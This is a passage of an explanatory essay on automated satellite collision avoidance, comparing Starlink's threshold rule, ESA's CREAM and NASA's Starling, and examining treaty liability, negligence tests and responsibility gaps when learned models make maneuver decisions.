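Under a safety plan that SpaceX gave the regulator in about 2021, its satellites assess risk and plan maneuvers "without human input", while people oversee them. Staff can order a satellite to hold its course during an encounter if the other operator would rather move. Tesmanian's *SpaceX’s Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan* quotes the plan at length.

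In practice, nearly all of Starlink's maneuvers belong under "acts alone" rather than "acts unless vetoed", despite that power to intervene. SpaceX describes stopping a maneuver at another operator's request, but none of these accounts mentions staff reviewing maneuvers one by one. People decide earlier, when they choose the threshold, although some would object that setting a threshold is not the same as authorizing a maneuver.

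### Why Starlink can afford needless maneuvers

SpaceX's threshold leads to far more needless maneuvers than the usual one, so an operator can accept it only if each maneuver requires very few resources.

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision would cost an operator $100 million. A maneuver that removes a 3 in 10 million risk of collision is then worth making only if it costs less than $30, compared with $10,000 at the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000.

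Starlink's maneuvers come closer to the lower figure than most. The satellites' ion thrusters need little propellant for a given change of speed. The satellites also often make small daily maneuvers to stay in position, and the software can alter one of those instead of adding another. No analyst works on the case, and with thousands of satellites in the network, a slight detour by one probably affects few customers. SpaceX also has more to lose from a collision than a small operator does, because the debris would threaten its other satellites at similar altitudes. However, SpaceX says the maneuvers "carry considerable cost".

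The tradeoffs are different for ESA, whose satellites each maneuver little more than once a year. In *Artificial intelligence is learning how to dodge space junk in orbit*, Holger Krag, then ESA's head of space safety, said that maneuvers used fuel and caused data loss, and that the agency also had to book extra passes over ground stations and keep a team of experts available around the clock.

An observatory might have enough spare fuel for 60 avoidance maneuvers, each of which interrupts observations for half a day. At ESA's rate, the fuel would outlast the satellite. At 40 maneuvers a year, close to Starlink's rate, it would run out in 18 months, and the observatory would lose 20 days of data a year. Copying SpaceX's threshold would end the mission early to remove a risk that was already tiny. Such an operator has the most to gain from a model that identifies unnecessary maneuvers.

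Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts that Starlink's approach is sustainable even for Starlink. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), he said that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and shortening their lives by burning fuel. He also pointed out that doubling the number of satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. Starlink's total for the six months was 39% higher than for the previous six months.

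### Dividing responsibility by time

When both satellites can move, a threshold does not determine which one should. Starlink usually moves its own. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months, though SpaceX says exact counts are difficult.

Under one such agreement, with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance maneuvers between the two fleets, and NASA announces its planned maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the announced path. According to Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, the arrangement works well on the whole, but it puts the entire burden of moving on one side and restricts the other.

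For satellites that pass through Starlink's altitudes on the way to another orbit, SpaceX normally uses what it calls time-domain deconfliction. The operator of the satellite in transit is responsible for avoiding a collision early on, and SpaceX takes over close to TCA. Suppose a satellite is climbing to a higher orbit and will pass near a Starlink satellite in three days. Its operator can adjust the climb while a slight change is still enough. If the risk is still above SpaceX's threshold at the agreed handover, say 12 hours before TCA, the Starlink satellite moves.

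This suits a human team on one side and software on the other, because the people handle the slow part of the decision and the software handles the fast part. They don't have to contact each other about each encounter. The method also gives two chances to prevent a collision. If each side independently failed once in 100 encounters, both would fail once in 10,000. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both sides may rely on the same misleading tracking data. The method also depends on the first operator leaving its path alone after the handover, since a late change could leave both satellites moving at once.

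### NASA's test with Starling

When both satellites plan their own maneuvers at short notice, each operator may learn the other's plan too late. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues call this case "simply not resolvable" with the existing screening service. Hejduk and Newman say in *Automating Maneuvers* that operators can tolerate the service's delays if they design for them from the start. But a system that reacts faster needs faster screening.

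Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that maneuver on their own, was originally due to fly at about 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink constellation. NASA and SpaceX therefore designed a service meant to screen a new path against those of other participants in under a minute. For each risky approach, an operator can mark the responsibility for moving as "claimed" or "refused", or leave it at "none". If one operator claims it, the other should keep its satellite on course. An operator might refuse simply because its satellite has no working thruster, but the other operator then knows not to wait for it to move.

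In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out a maneuver on its own to resolve a close approach with a Starlink satellite. NASA's *What is Starling*, revised a year later, calls the event a "conjunction simulation test". That fits the original plan, under which the researchers would lower the threshold so that harmless approaches triggered a response. People would watch with kill switches and handle any approach above the usual thresholds by hand.

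Starling therefore belongs under "acts unless vetoed", but only for encounters that posed little danger. The test showed that two operators' systems can agree on which satellite moves, and that the satellite can then move without step-by-step instructions. It did not test judgment about a serious risk. The software in the 2023 paper calculates a Pc and acts when that exceeds a limit, much as Starlink's does.

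### ESA's CREAM program

ESA's Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation program (CREAM) does include learned models, but they have far less authority. *Update on ESA's Space Safety Programme and its Cornerstone on Collision Avoidance* (Flohrer, Merz and colleagues, 2020) describes the program's three initial strands: automated decisions, ways to send commands at the last moment, and coordination between operators. One aim was to decide later, when better tracking has ruled out more false alarms. Because this also leaves less time for a person to approve the maneuver, success would put operators under more pressure to delegate decisions to software.

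The decision software, AutoCA, comes from the Spanish company GMV. *AUTOCA Autonomous Collision Avoidance System* (Stroe, Stanculescu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. A learned model predicts what the uncertainty about the other object will be 72, 48 and 24 hours before TCA and at TCA itself. The software then generates many possible miss distances to estimate how the Pc may develop. If the event still looks dangerous, ordinary code searches for a maneuver within limits the operator sets, such as the largest speed change the thrusters can produce.

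The learned model supplies only one input, but that input can determine the answer. For the rocket fragment, smaller uncertainties alone brought the Pc from above the usual threshold to far below it. If the model forecasts such a change, that is a reason for the software to recommend waiting. But if no radar then observes the fragment, the forecast will have been wrong, and it may be too late to act. Users can also retrain the model at any time, and the same messages could then lead to a different recommendation even though nobody had changed a threshold.

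For now, a person decides whether to act on that recommendation. In 2021, Krag said ESA hoped to automate the final decision within a few years. According to ESA's *CREAM* (2025), the system still ran on the ground in August 2025, issuing alerts and proposing maneuvers for control teams to carry out. ESA was preparing to test it in orbit, both as software on other missions and on a dedicated satellite.

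In February 2026, GMV (2026) announced that it was combining the parts of CREAM for shadow operations, in which the software makes decisions alongside the usual team but does not control the satellite. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) still describes AutoCA as a tool that makes recommendations. Its companion, AutoSTM, uses written rules to identify which operator should move its satellite, and can refer disputes to a mediator.

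Research on learned models has lacked a record of what software and analysts each decided about the same real events with the same data. Shadow operations could supply one, but to be useful it would have to include the events in which both decided not to maneuver, and the analysts would have to commit to their decisions before seeing the software's recommendation.

### Other constellations

Much less is public about other operators. SpaceNews reported a general shift from manual to automated operations as constellations grew. It also reported that 18 to 20 customers, with roughly 500 satellites in total, used products from Kayhan, an American company whose software helps operators respond to conjunctions. That shows demand for automation, but not how many of those customers let software act without approval. OneWeb has arrangements with SpaceX for when its satellites pass through Starlink's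 altitudes, but these also reveal little about whether people or software make OneWeb's own decisions.

Judging by NASA's handbook, Starlink is probably not alone at its end of the scale. But few operators have to report their maneuvers, as SpaceX complains, and without those reports nobody can place most fleets on the scale with any confidence.

### Is Starlink evidence for learned models?

Starlink has by far the largest public record of delegated decisions. By March 2026 its satellites had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience, according to SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). SpaceX reports only one event that produced debris in seven years, at low speed and shortly after a deployment. One might conclude from this record that software can be trusted to make the go/no-go decision, and that learned models can be too because they are more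 sophisticated.

The first half of that argument is somewhat persuasive, since SpaceX has shown that software can plan and carry out hundreds of thousands of maneuvers without a person approving each one. The second half fails because, as far as anyone outside the company can tell, that software follows a threshold rule.

That rule also removes the need for the judgment that researchers want learned models to make. The 30 events on which the six analysts disagreed mostly had a Pc near 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times SpaceX's threshold. Starlink's software would have maneuvered for nearly all of them. It does not need to predict whether a rising Pc will fall again or assess whether a large covariance is misleading, because at that level it maneuvers in either case. A model that cancelled some of those maneuvers to save fuel would expose satellites to risks that Starlink's rule avoids.

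The safety of the existing rule is hard to measure because SpaceX does not publish the distribution of Pc across its 207,152 maneuvers, so outsiders cannot tell how many collisions they prevented. If every maneuver had responded to a Pc of exactly 3 in 10 million, skipping them all would have caused 0.06 collisions on average over the six months, with a 94% chance of none. If the average Pc was 1 in 100,000, skipping them would have caused about two on average.

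It is also unclear how much risk remains after a maneuver. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver leaves a collision probability of about 1 in a million, and that Starlink may reach a million maneuvers by June 2027. That implies about one expected collision. However, Starlink now maneuvers at a risk of 3 in 10 million, which is already lower than 1 in a million, so his figure may fit the older threshold better. If each maneuver brings the risk below the current threshold, a million maneuvers leave less than 0.3 expected collisions. With the thirtyfold reduction that NASA recommends, they leave about 0.01. All of these estimates assume that the calculated probabilities are right.

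SpaceX could test a learned model on its own data by running the model in the background and recording which maneuvers it would have cancelled. Because the maneuvers prevent nearly every dangerous approach, SpaceX would also have to save the paths its satellites would have followed without them and check those paths against later tracking of the other objects. SpaceX is better placed to do this than any research group that has published a model so far, because its satellites make more than 200,000 maneuvers every six months and its cameras continually observe those objects.

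## Legal fault when software makes the decision

Suppose the rocket fragment is instead a working satellite owned by a company in another country. A learned model chooses no-go, the satellites collide, and the other company loses $100 million. The space treaties give that company no claim against the software, its developer or the operator, because they place the duties on states.

### Why the claim goes to a state

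The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the older of the two main treaties (both in United Nations, 2002), has three articles that matter after a collision.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. Those companies' activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article does not require anyone at the company to approve each maneuver, so a state could license a fully automatic fleet and supervise it through reports and license conditions. A state that never asked how the software had performed in tests would find it harder to argue that it had supervised the activity.

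Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, notes that the article does not explicitly require fault or state a connection with Article VI.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for the interests of other states. They must also consult beforehand if they have reason to believe that a planned activity could cause harmful interference. An operator that ignored another's warning about a close approach might put its state in breach. But the article sets no collision-probability threshold for maneuvering and no right-of-way rule, so it gives little guidance on ordinary decisions about whether to maneuver.

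The Liability Convention of 1972 calls any state that meets one of the conditions in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty a launching state, and a satellite can have several launching states. If one country procures a launch and another carries it out from the territory of a third, all three are launching states, and the victim's state can seek full compensation from any of them.

The victim's state must prove different things depending on where the damage happens. For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, Article II of the Convention makes the launching state absolutely liable, so it pays even if everyone was careful. For damage to another state's satellite in orbit, Article III requires fault by the launching state or by "persons for whom it is responsible". If a satellite is wrecked after a decision not to maneuver, compensation therefore depends on whether that decision was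 faulty when a piece hits another satellite, but not when a piece falls on a house.

The company's government has to present the claim for it through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If negotiation does not settle the claim within a year, either state can call for a three-member Claims Commission, whose award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound by it. The company can instead sue in the launching state's courts, but its government cannot then pursue the same damage under the Convention.

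The Convention also excludes damage that a launching state's object causes to that state's own nationals. If a Starlink satellite hit another American company's satellite, the dispute would fall under US domestic law.

### What counts as fault

Article I of the Convention defines damage, launching state and space object, but not fault. Lawyers interpret fault in two main ways. The first is negligence, meaning a failure to take the care a reasonable operator would. The second is the breach of a legal duty, regardless of what the operator knew or intended.

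Breach is easier to prove where clear rules exist. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes an imaginary accident in which a crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to a machine-learning collision-avoidance system. The system fails, and the ship hits a vessel whose crew expected it to follow the international collision regulations. A court could compare the ship's course with those regulations. Satellite operators have no equivalent treaty, and NASA's collision-probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 is only a recommendation.

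Software makes the problem harder because Article III refers to the fault of states and persons, and a model is neither. One answer is to treat the model's output as the operator's own decision and ask whether a careful operator with the same messages would have made it. Another is to ask only whether the people involved chose a suitable model, tested it, set a sensible threshold and watched for failures.

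The second approach stays closer to the wording, but it could leave the victim without compensation. If the staff tested the model properly and it still made a decision that no competent analyst would have made, nobody would be at fault. An operator could then reduce its state's risk of liability by handing decisions to software, which seems bad for everyone else in orbit. The first approach avoids this, and it treats software much as the law treats employees, whose employers are usually liable for their mistakes at work.

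A third possibility is to make states absolutely liable for collisions that automated decisions cause. The Convention lets states extend it by further agreement, so they could do this without replacing the treaty. But they would have to define which decisions count as automated, and operators might keep an analyst on duty mainly to stay under the fault rule.

### Why Iridium–Cosmos settled nothing

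The 2009 collision between the Iridium and Cosmos satellites produced no ruling on fault that could serve as a precedent. According to the *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021), the only claim filed under the Convention by then was Canada's against the Soviet Union. Canada claimed C$6 million after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over its territory in 1978. The damage was on the ground, so Canada did not have to prove fault.

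Neither the United States nor Russia, then, had filed a claim under the Liability Convention over the 2009 collision, although that count would not include a private settlement. The owners of both satellites were known almost at once, so the one-year limit for filing a claim would have run out in early 2010.

A claim would have been difficult even if filed in time. Iridium's satellite had gone up on a Russian rocket from Kazakhstan, which made Russia a launching state of both satellites. To show Russian fault, the United States would have needed to argue that leaving a dead satellite in orbit was careless or unlawful. The Convention contains no duty to remove debris, as *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) points out. Russia could have argued that Iridium should have moved its satellite, but the public warnings had not singled out this approach, and the Cosmos satellite was worth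 very little by then.

The 1996 collision between a French satellite and a piece of an Ariane rocket was an even less suitable test because the rocket had lifted off from French territory, which made France a launching state of the object that damaged its own satellite.

*New Avenues of Space Sustainability* calls fault-based liability in orbit "nearly inoperative in practice" because tracking before a collision is seldom good enough to prove which object and operator were at fault. This is a serious obstacle when an unidentified fragment destroys a satellite. In the 2009 collision, everyone knew which objects had collided, but nobody had established how much care the operators owed each other, a question that better tracking alone will not settle.

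### How much care is enough

Domestic courts have more experience with this question. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. Someone is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Many operators already compare the same quantities when they choose a threshold. An operator thinking only of its own interests would count its own satellite in L, while a court deciding what it owed to others would count theirs.

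The next table applies the test to someone else's $100 million satellite, assuming a maneuver would remove all the risk.

| Pc | Expected loss to the other owner | If a maneuver costs $10,000 | If a maneuver costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million | $500 | Staying is acceptable | Staying is careless |
| 5 in 100,000 | $5,000 | Staying is acceptable | Staying is careless |
| 2.7 in 10,000 | $27,000 | Staying is careless | Staying is careless |

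Under this test, an operator whose maneuvers are far more expensive does not have to match SpaceX's low threshold, and SpaceX could be careless in a case where a small observatory would not be. A Claims Commission would not have to use Hand's formula, and the answer depends heavily on L. Including the damage that debris might do to other satellites would raise L and could change the results in the first two rows for the more expensive maneuver.

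An operator might instead defend itself by showing that it followed normal practice. US law gives that defense limited weight. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. English law gives professionals more protection. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did. Later courts added that the practice must be logically defensible.

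The disagreement among the six analysts protects the operator under *Bolam*. In each of the 30 survey events, at least one analyst did not recommend a maneuver, so an operator that stayed on course could have found a qualified analyst to defend the decision. Under Hand's test, the number of analysts who would have stayed on course matters much less than whether staying was worth the risk.

The disagreement weakens any claim, by the operator or the victim, that one practice is normal. But most of the survey's events were close to the usual threshold. If reliable data had shown a collision probability of 1 in 100, an operator would have trouble finding a competent analyst to say that not maneuvering was reasonable.

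### When the model chooses no-go and the satellites collide

In the opening example, the collision alone does not prove fault. If the Pc was 5 in 100,000 and the messages looked sound, most operators would have left the satellite alone. The victim's state would have a stronger case if it could show that the operator departed from its own rules. Suppose the operator normally moves a satellite when the Pc reaches 1 in 10,000, the final Pc was 2.7 in 10,000, and the model returned no-go because it predicted that the risk would fall. The operator would then need evidence that the model's forecasts should be trusted over the reported Pc, which the published studies do not provide.

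A collision can also be evidence that the data were wrong. For example, a million events might each have a reported probability of collision (Pc) of 1 in a million, but in 1 of every 1,000 events the data might be so misleading that the true risk is 1 in 1,000.

- The 999,000 sound events produce about one collision (999,000 × 0.000001).
- The 1,000 misleading events also produce about one (1,000 × 0.001).

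After a collision, there would therefore be an even chance that the data had been misleading, even though they are misleading in only 0.1% of all events. To prove the operator careless, the victim's state would still have to show that an attentive operator could have noticed the problem, for instance because the forecast covered a longer period than the tracking behind it.

To prove fault, investigators would need the messages as the model received them, its exact version, its output, the threshold in force and the results of earlier tests. Unlike an analyst, a saved model can be rerun on the same messages. Investigators can also change one input at a time and test the model on thousands of similar events to see whether it makes the mistake rarely or regularly. They cannot do this if the operator has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the earlier version, and that failure might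 become part of the argument about whether the operator took enough care.

The Convention gives the victim's state no explicit power to demand these records. An operator that has them may be reluctant to release them, and its government may support that for security reasons. Without the records, an outsider could reconstruct the collision probability from public tracking data but could not easily learn why the satellite did not maneuver.

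### When a maneuver causes a different collision

If the model orders a maneuver that avoids the first object but leads to a collision with a third satellite two days later, the victim's state has a better case because the standard of care is clearer. NASA advises operators in its guidance to screen the new path before they maneuver, and hardly anyone disputes this. An operator that skipped the screening, or let the model send commands before the results arrived, would have trouble defending itself.

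If the operator did screen the path, the main evidence would be what the screening could have shown. The third satellite's operator may not have shared its planned path, or may have maneuvered after the screening. In either case, that operator could be partly or wholly at fault, despite being the victim. Announcements and time stamps would be more important evidence than the model's internal workings.

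The case is harder if the operator knew about the new risk and accepted it. Suppose the maneuver removed a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting the first object and created a 1 in 20,000 risk of hitting the third. The total risk fell by a factor of 20, so the decision looks sensible even though it ended badly. But the third satellite was in no danger before the maneuver, and the operator put it at a small risk to save its own satellite. Whether that shows due regard probably depends on whether a safer path was available and whether the operator warned the other owner.

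A model trained only to protect its own satellite may often do so by increasing the risk to others. To defend such a decision, the operator would want to show that the model's training reward counted harm to others, or that a separate program rejected paths above a fixed risk limit.

The first object's launching state would normally owe nothing, because its object did not hit anything. If debris from the collision then destroyed a fourth satellite, Article IV would apply to the launching states of the two objects that collided. The fourth satellite's state would still have to prove fault. If both launching states were liable, it could claim full compensation from either, and they would divide the amount according to their shares of the fault, or equally if those shares could not be established.

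### When an analyst overrides a correct model

In the third case, the model chooses to maneuver, the analyst cancels the maneuver, and the satellites collide. This case fits Article III of the Liability Convention most easily because the analyst is a person and the Outer Space Treaty makes the operator's state responsible for the operator's activities. The collision showed that the model was right, but the analyst did not know this at the time, and fault depends on what a careful person would have done with the information then available.

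By the earlier estimate, about 1,900 go decisions from DLR's LSTM avert one collision, so an analyst who cancelled one of those maneuvers would almost certainly see no collision. But if a collision would destroy a $100 million satellite, the expected loss from cancelling is $100 million / 1,900, or about $53,000, while the maneuver costs $10,000. Under Hand's test, the override would therefore be careless if the operator had good evidence for that error rate and the analyst had no information that the model lacked.

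An analyst who overrides a model today could reasonably say that its error rates in simulation may not hold in orbit. That defense would weaken if years of shadow operations showed that overrides made matters worse, but nobody has such evidence yet. Eventually, an operator that refused to use a well-tested model might be held liable, as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) were for not equipping their tugs with working radios.

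The best evidence would be the reason the analyst wrote down before the encounter. "The other operator has promised to move" is a good reason if someone can confirm the call. "The model gives too many alarms" is a weaker one, though the fault may lie more with the operator for choosing that model than with the analyst.

If courts looked only for human mistakes, an operator might forbid its analysts to override the model, because an analyst could be blamed for a bad override, while a model's error may leave no identifiable person to blame. This is another reason to judge the model's decisions as the operator's own. How much real control an approving analyst has, and what the analyst deserves blame for, are separate questions.

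### What US licenses require

An operator's license can impose the specific duties that the treaties lack. In the United States, commercial satellites generally need a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), mainly because they use radio frequencies. On July 22, 2026, the FCC adopted new satellite rules, Part 100, to replace Part 25. Neenan (2026) reported in *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* that the vote was unanimous, although the leaders of the House Science Committee had asked the agency to postpone it.

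The FCC's order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) requires licensees, and foreign operators with permission to serve the US market, to share their ephemeris data. It encourages updates every eight hours. This requirement could be important in a dispute over fault. If an operator withheld its planned path, as the other company did in SpaceX's 2025 example, and doing so breached its license, a court would have a specific failure to consider. In US negligence cases, the breach of a safety rule can help prove carelessness.

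In the same document, the FCC asked for comments on whether operators should have to report high-risk events and satellites that cannot maneuver as intended, whether to require more frequent updates, and whether satellites should keep the ability to avoid collisions until they re-enter the atmosphere. These were still proposals and questions when the agency released the order. Reports on high-risk events would be especially useful, since they could show what operators usually do at a given Pc. At present, a court would have little to rely on beyond NASA's guidance and a survey of six analysts.

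The order is also somewhat at odds with the treaty's requirement of continuing supervision. The FCC describes its approach as "default to yes", meaning it presumes that an application meeting its rules is in the public interest, and most licenses now last 20 years by default. An operator could retrain a collision-avoidance model hundreds of times in that period. The agency keeps its power to enforce the rules, but an applicant's initial certification provides little information about models trained later.

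Other agencies may take over some of the review. The Office of Space Commerce has proposed a voluntary certification for missions that no agency clearly regulates. The FCC plans to incorporate these certificates into its licenses where it can.

### The proposed EU Space Act

The EU has proposed common rules for space activities. The International Bar Association's *EU Space Act* describes them as the first comprehensive EU-wide framework in this area, covering safety, cybersecurity and sustainability. The safety rules would address congestion and collision risk. If they became binding duties, a victim's state could point to a breach without proving what a reasonable operator would do.

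In May 2026, member states had still not agreed on the scope of the EU Space Act or how it should treat satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act*. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) reported that national delegations nevertheless thought the compromise text was moving in the right direction.

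The European Parliament's industry committee approved its own version of the proposed EU Space Act on November 19 by 72 votes to one, and backed negotiations with the governments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). On December 8, SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reported that the governments had rejected a third rewrite. The act was therefore still a proposal in December 2026, and operators in Europe remained under national laws.

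### Suing the company that made the model

An operator that loses a satellite, or has to repay its government, may try to recover the money from its software supplier. It could not recover the satellite's value under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, so someone whose house was hit by a piece of the satellite might be able to claim under it. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

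A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

The contract between the operator and the software supplier often limits what the supplier has to pay. If the limit is one year's fees and the software costs $200,000 a year, the operator could recover at most 0.2% of a $100 million loss. The limit does not bind the owner of the other satellite in a collision, who never signed the contract, but that owner would have to prove that the supplier was negligent or the software was defective.

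The supplier could defend itself by blaming the operator's threshold or the operator's decision to retrain the model on its own data. It could also blame the tracking data, which may leave the operator with no one to sue. Congress has made the US government immune from lawsuits over the tracking services it provides, so an operator that relies on a faulty military warning cannot expect compensation for it.

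Before buying a model, operators should therefore settle who keeps copies of each version, who tests the model after retraining, and whether the supplier must help with an investigation.

### Waivers and insurance

Companies that work together on a launch usually agree not to sue each other. US law requires such cross-waivers for licensed launches, so the launch company and its customers each bear their own losses. These waivers do not cover a satellite's later years in orbit, and they do not bind other companies whose satellites might be hit. Two large operators could sign a similar agreement for collisions between their fleets. This would spare them an argument over fault but remove one financial reason to be careful with each other's satellites.

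A government that pays an international claim may want its money back. National law can require the operator to repay part of the sum, according to the Canadian report, and the FCC sought comment on indemnification in 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). In Britain, all licenses under the Space Industry Act 2018 have limited the operator's liability since February 2026, according to *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*. A limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves taxpayers to cover any loss above it.

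Property insurance pays for the operator's own satellite, usually regardless of who was at fault. Liability insurance pays other people when the operator is legally responsible, so its value depends on the same unsettled question of what counts as fault. Some operators must post the FCC's new $10 million surety bond to show that they will build the systems they have applied for. The bond provides neither kind of insurance, and it falls to zero once 90% of the satellites are in orbit.

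Insurers can act without a treaty or a court ruling. They could charge more to cover a model that has no test record, or refuse a claim if the operator retrained the model without telling them. An insurer that covered several fleets could also compare how often each one maneuvers at the same collision probability, which few regulators can do with the reports they receive now.

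## Who is accountable when a person only supervises

Courts and treaties settle who pays for a collision, but not who should have prevented it, who has to explain it or who deserves blame. When an on-call analyst makes the decision, one person often fills all three roles. When a machine-learning model makes it and the analyst only supervises, the roles may fall to different people, or nobody may deserve blame.

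### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain that people debating AI seldom specify which kind of responsibility they mean. They distinguish blame, the duty to give reasons, and the duty to prevent harm. The table adds a fourth kind, which is merely having helped cause the harm. For example, a technician who miscalibrates a radar can help cause a collision without having a duty to watch for one. An analyst who left a satellite on course may owe the other satellite's owner an explanation, but deserves no blame if the messages gave no sign of danger.

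| Kind | If the analyst decides | If a learned model decides and the analyst supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The analyst's choice and the tracking data | The tracking data, the training data, the threshold and the limits on the software |
| Duty to prevent it | Mainly the analyst on shift | Mainly the people who test the model and set its limits, though the analyst must still act on warnings |
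| Having to explain it | The analyst, who can give reasons | Developers for the training, managers for authorizing the model, the analyst for any response |
| Deserving blame | The analyst, if careless | Anyone who could have foreseen and prevented the mistake, which may be nobody |

Much of the analyst's discretion moves to people who never see the encounter. A manager picks the threshold months ahead, and a data team decides which past events the model learns from. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same shift in government offices, where software moved discretion from case managers who met citizens to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees.

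Public agencies also have a duty to explain their decisions to the public, and outsourcing can make this harder. If ESA one day let GMV's AutoCA software decide alone and it failed to prevent a collision, the agency would have to give its member states an explanation that perhaps only GMV's engineers could provide.

People may also fail to recognize their duty to prevent harm when a model takes over an analyst's work. An on-call analyst knows they are responsible for the satellite's safety. A data scientist who trained a network to forecast the next message may see the job as reducing forecast error, and may not know that the operator now cancels maneuvers based on those forecasts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat this as a separate responsibility gap, in which people don't know they have a duty or lack the means to fulfill it.

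### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that learning machines leave nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between suitable alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives its operator that control by stating what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
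3. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Human experts often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do or works too fast.
5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to deserve blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

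The third premise fits collision avoidance only partly. Matthias's strongest cases are machines that keep learning while they work, but DLR's network stopped learning when its training ended, so anyone with a copy can find out how it will respond to a given set of messages. But nobody can read its roughly 44,500 weights and say how it will handle a kind of encounter that no one has tried. Matthias says of neural networks in general that testing can show what a network does with a given input, but nobody can inspect what it has failed to learn.

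An operator could still know the network's error rate. Matthias rejects this answer in a footnote, arguing that statistics about elevators do not guarantee that any one elevator will work properly. That seems too strict for satellites. An analyst who applies a threshold of 1 in 10,000 also knows only the odds, and we don't usually conclude that the analyst isn't responsible for the choice.

The first premise is also open to doubt if it means control at the moment of the accident. A driver who falls asleep has no control of the car, but we still blame the driver for setting out tired. In the same way, an operator that gave a poorly tested model authority over a satellite could deserve blame for doing so, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings.

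His claim that simpler programs cannot do the work is weakest in collision avoidance, where Starlink's satellites appear to use a threshold rule. An operator that replaces such a rule with a less predictable learned model, perhaps to save fuel, can fairly be asked to justify that choice.

### Who is to blame for a missed collision

Suppose a learned model decides not to move a satellite, and the satellite hits the rocket fragment. In one case, the operator had trained the model only on events in which analysts had not moved the satellite, so the model greatly overestimated how often high risks fade. In another, the operator had tested the model for years against saved trajectories and found that it outperformed the operator's analysts, but the fragment then began to tumble, which changed its drag in a way that did not show up in any message.

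By Matthias's argument, both versions might leave nobody to blame, since nobody could have predicted that particular no-go. Other philosophers deny that this is a new problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller (2016) point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. In Simpson and Müller's view, builders of learning machines must reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person low, and make failures as rare as technology allows, and if they do, an accident for which nobody deserves blame is not a moral problem.

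That account works well for the tumbling fragment. It also means someone is to blame for the badly trained model, because checking how past maneuvers distort the data is a reasonable precaution. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the account assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable care for AI. Engineers have long experience of what a bridge must withstand, whereas researchers who train collision-avoidance models have not even agreed on what a correct decision is.

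Even with the badly trained model, there might be no obvious culprit. Perhaps the data team thought that operations staff would check the forecasts against real events, operations staff thought that the supplier had done so, and the supplier had tested an earlier version. Each would then have a partial excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it existed in bureaucracies long before machine learning. A fixed threshold rule could also cause it if nobody remembered who had chosen the threshold.

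Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that these gaps give people less reason to be careful if they can expect to escape blame, make victims less likely to receive compensation, and may lead the public to look for a scapegoat. The analyst on duty that night would be the obvious scapegoat because theirs is the only name in the log, even though they had the least influence over the model.

### Does human approval restore responsibility?

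One remedy is to have the model recommend actions that a person must approve. Each decision then has a named approver, but that person also needs enough time and information to disagree.

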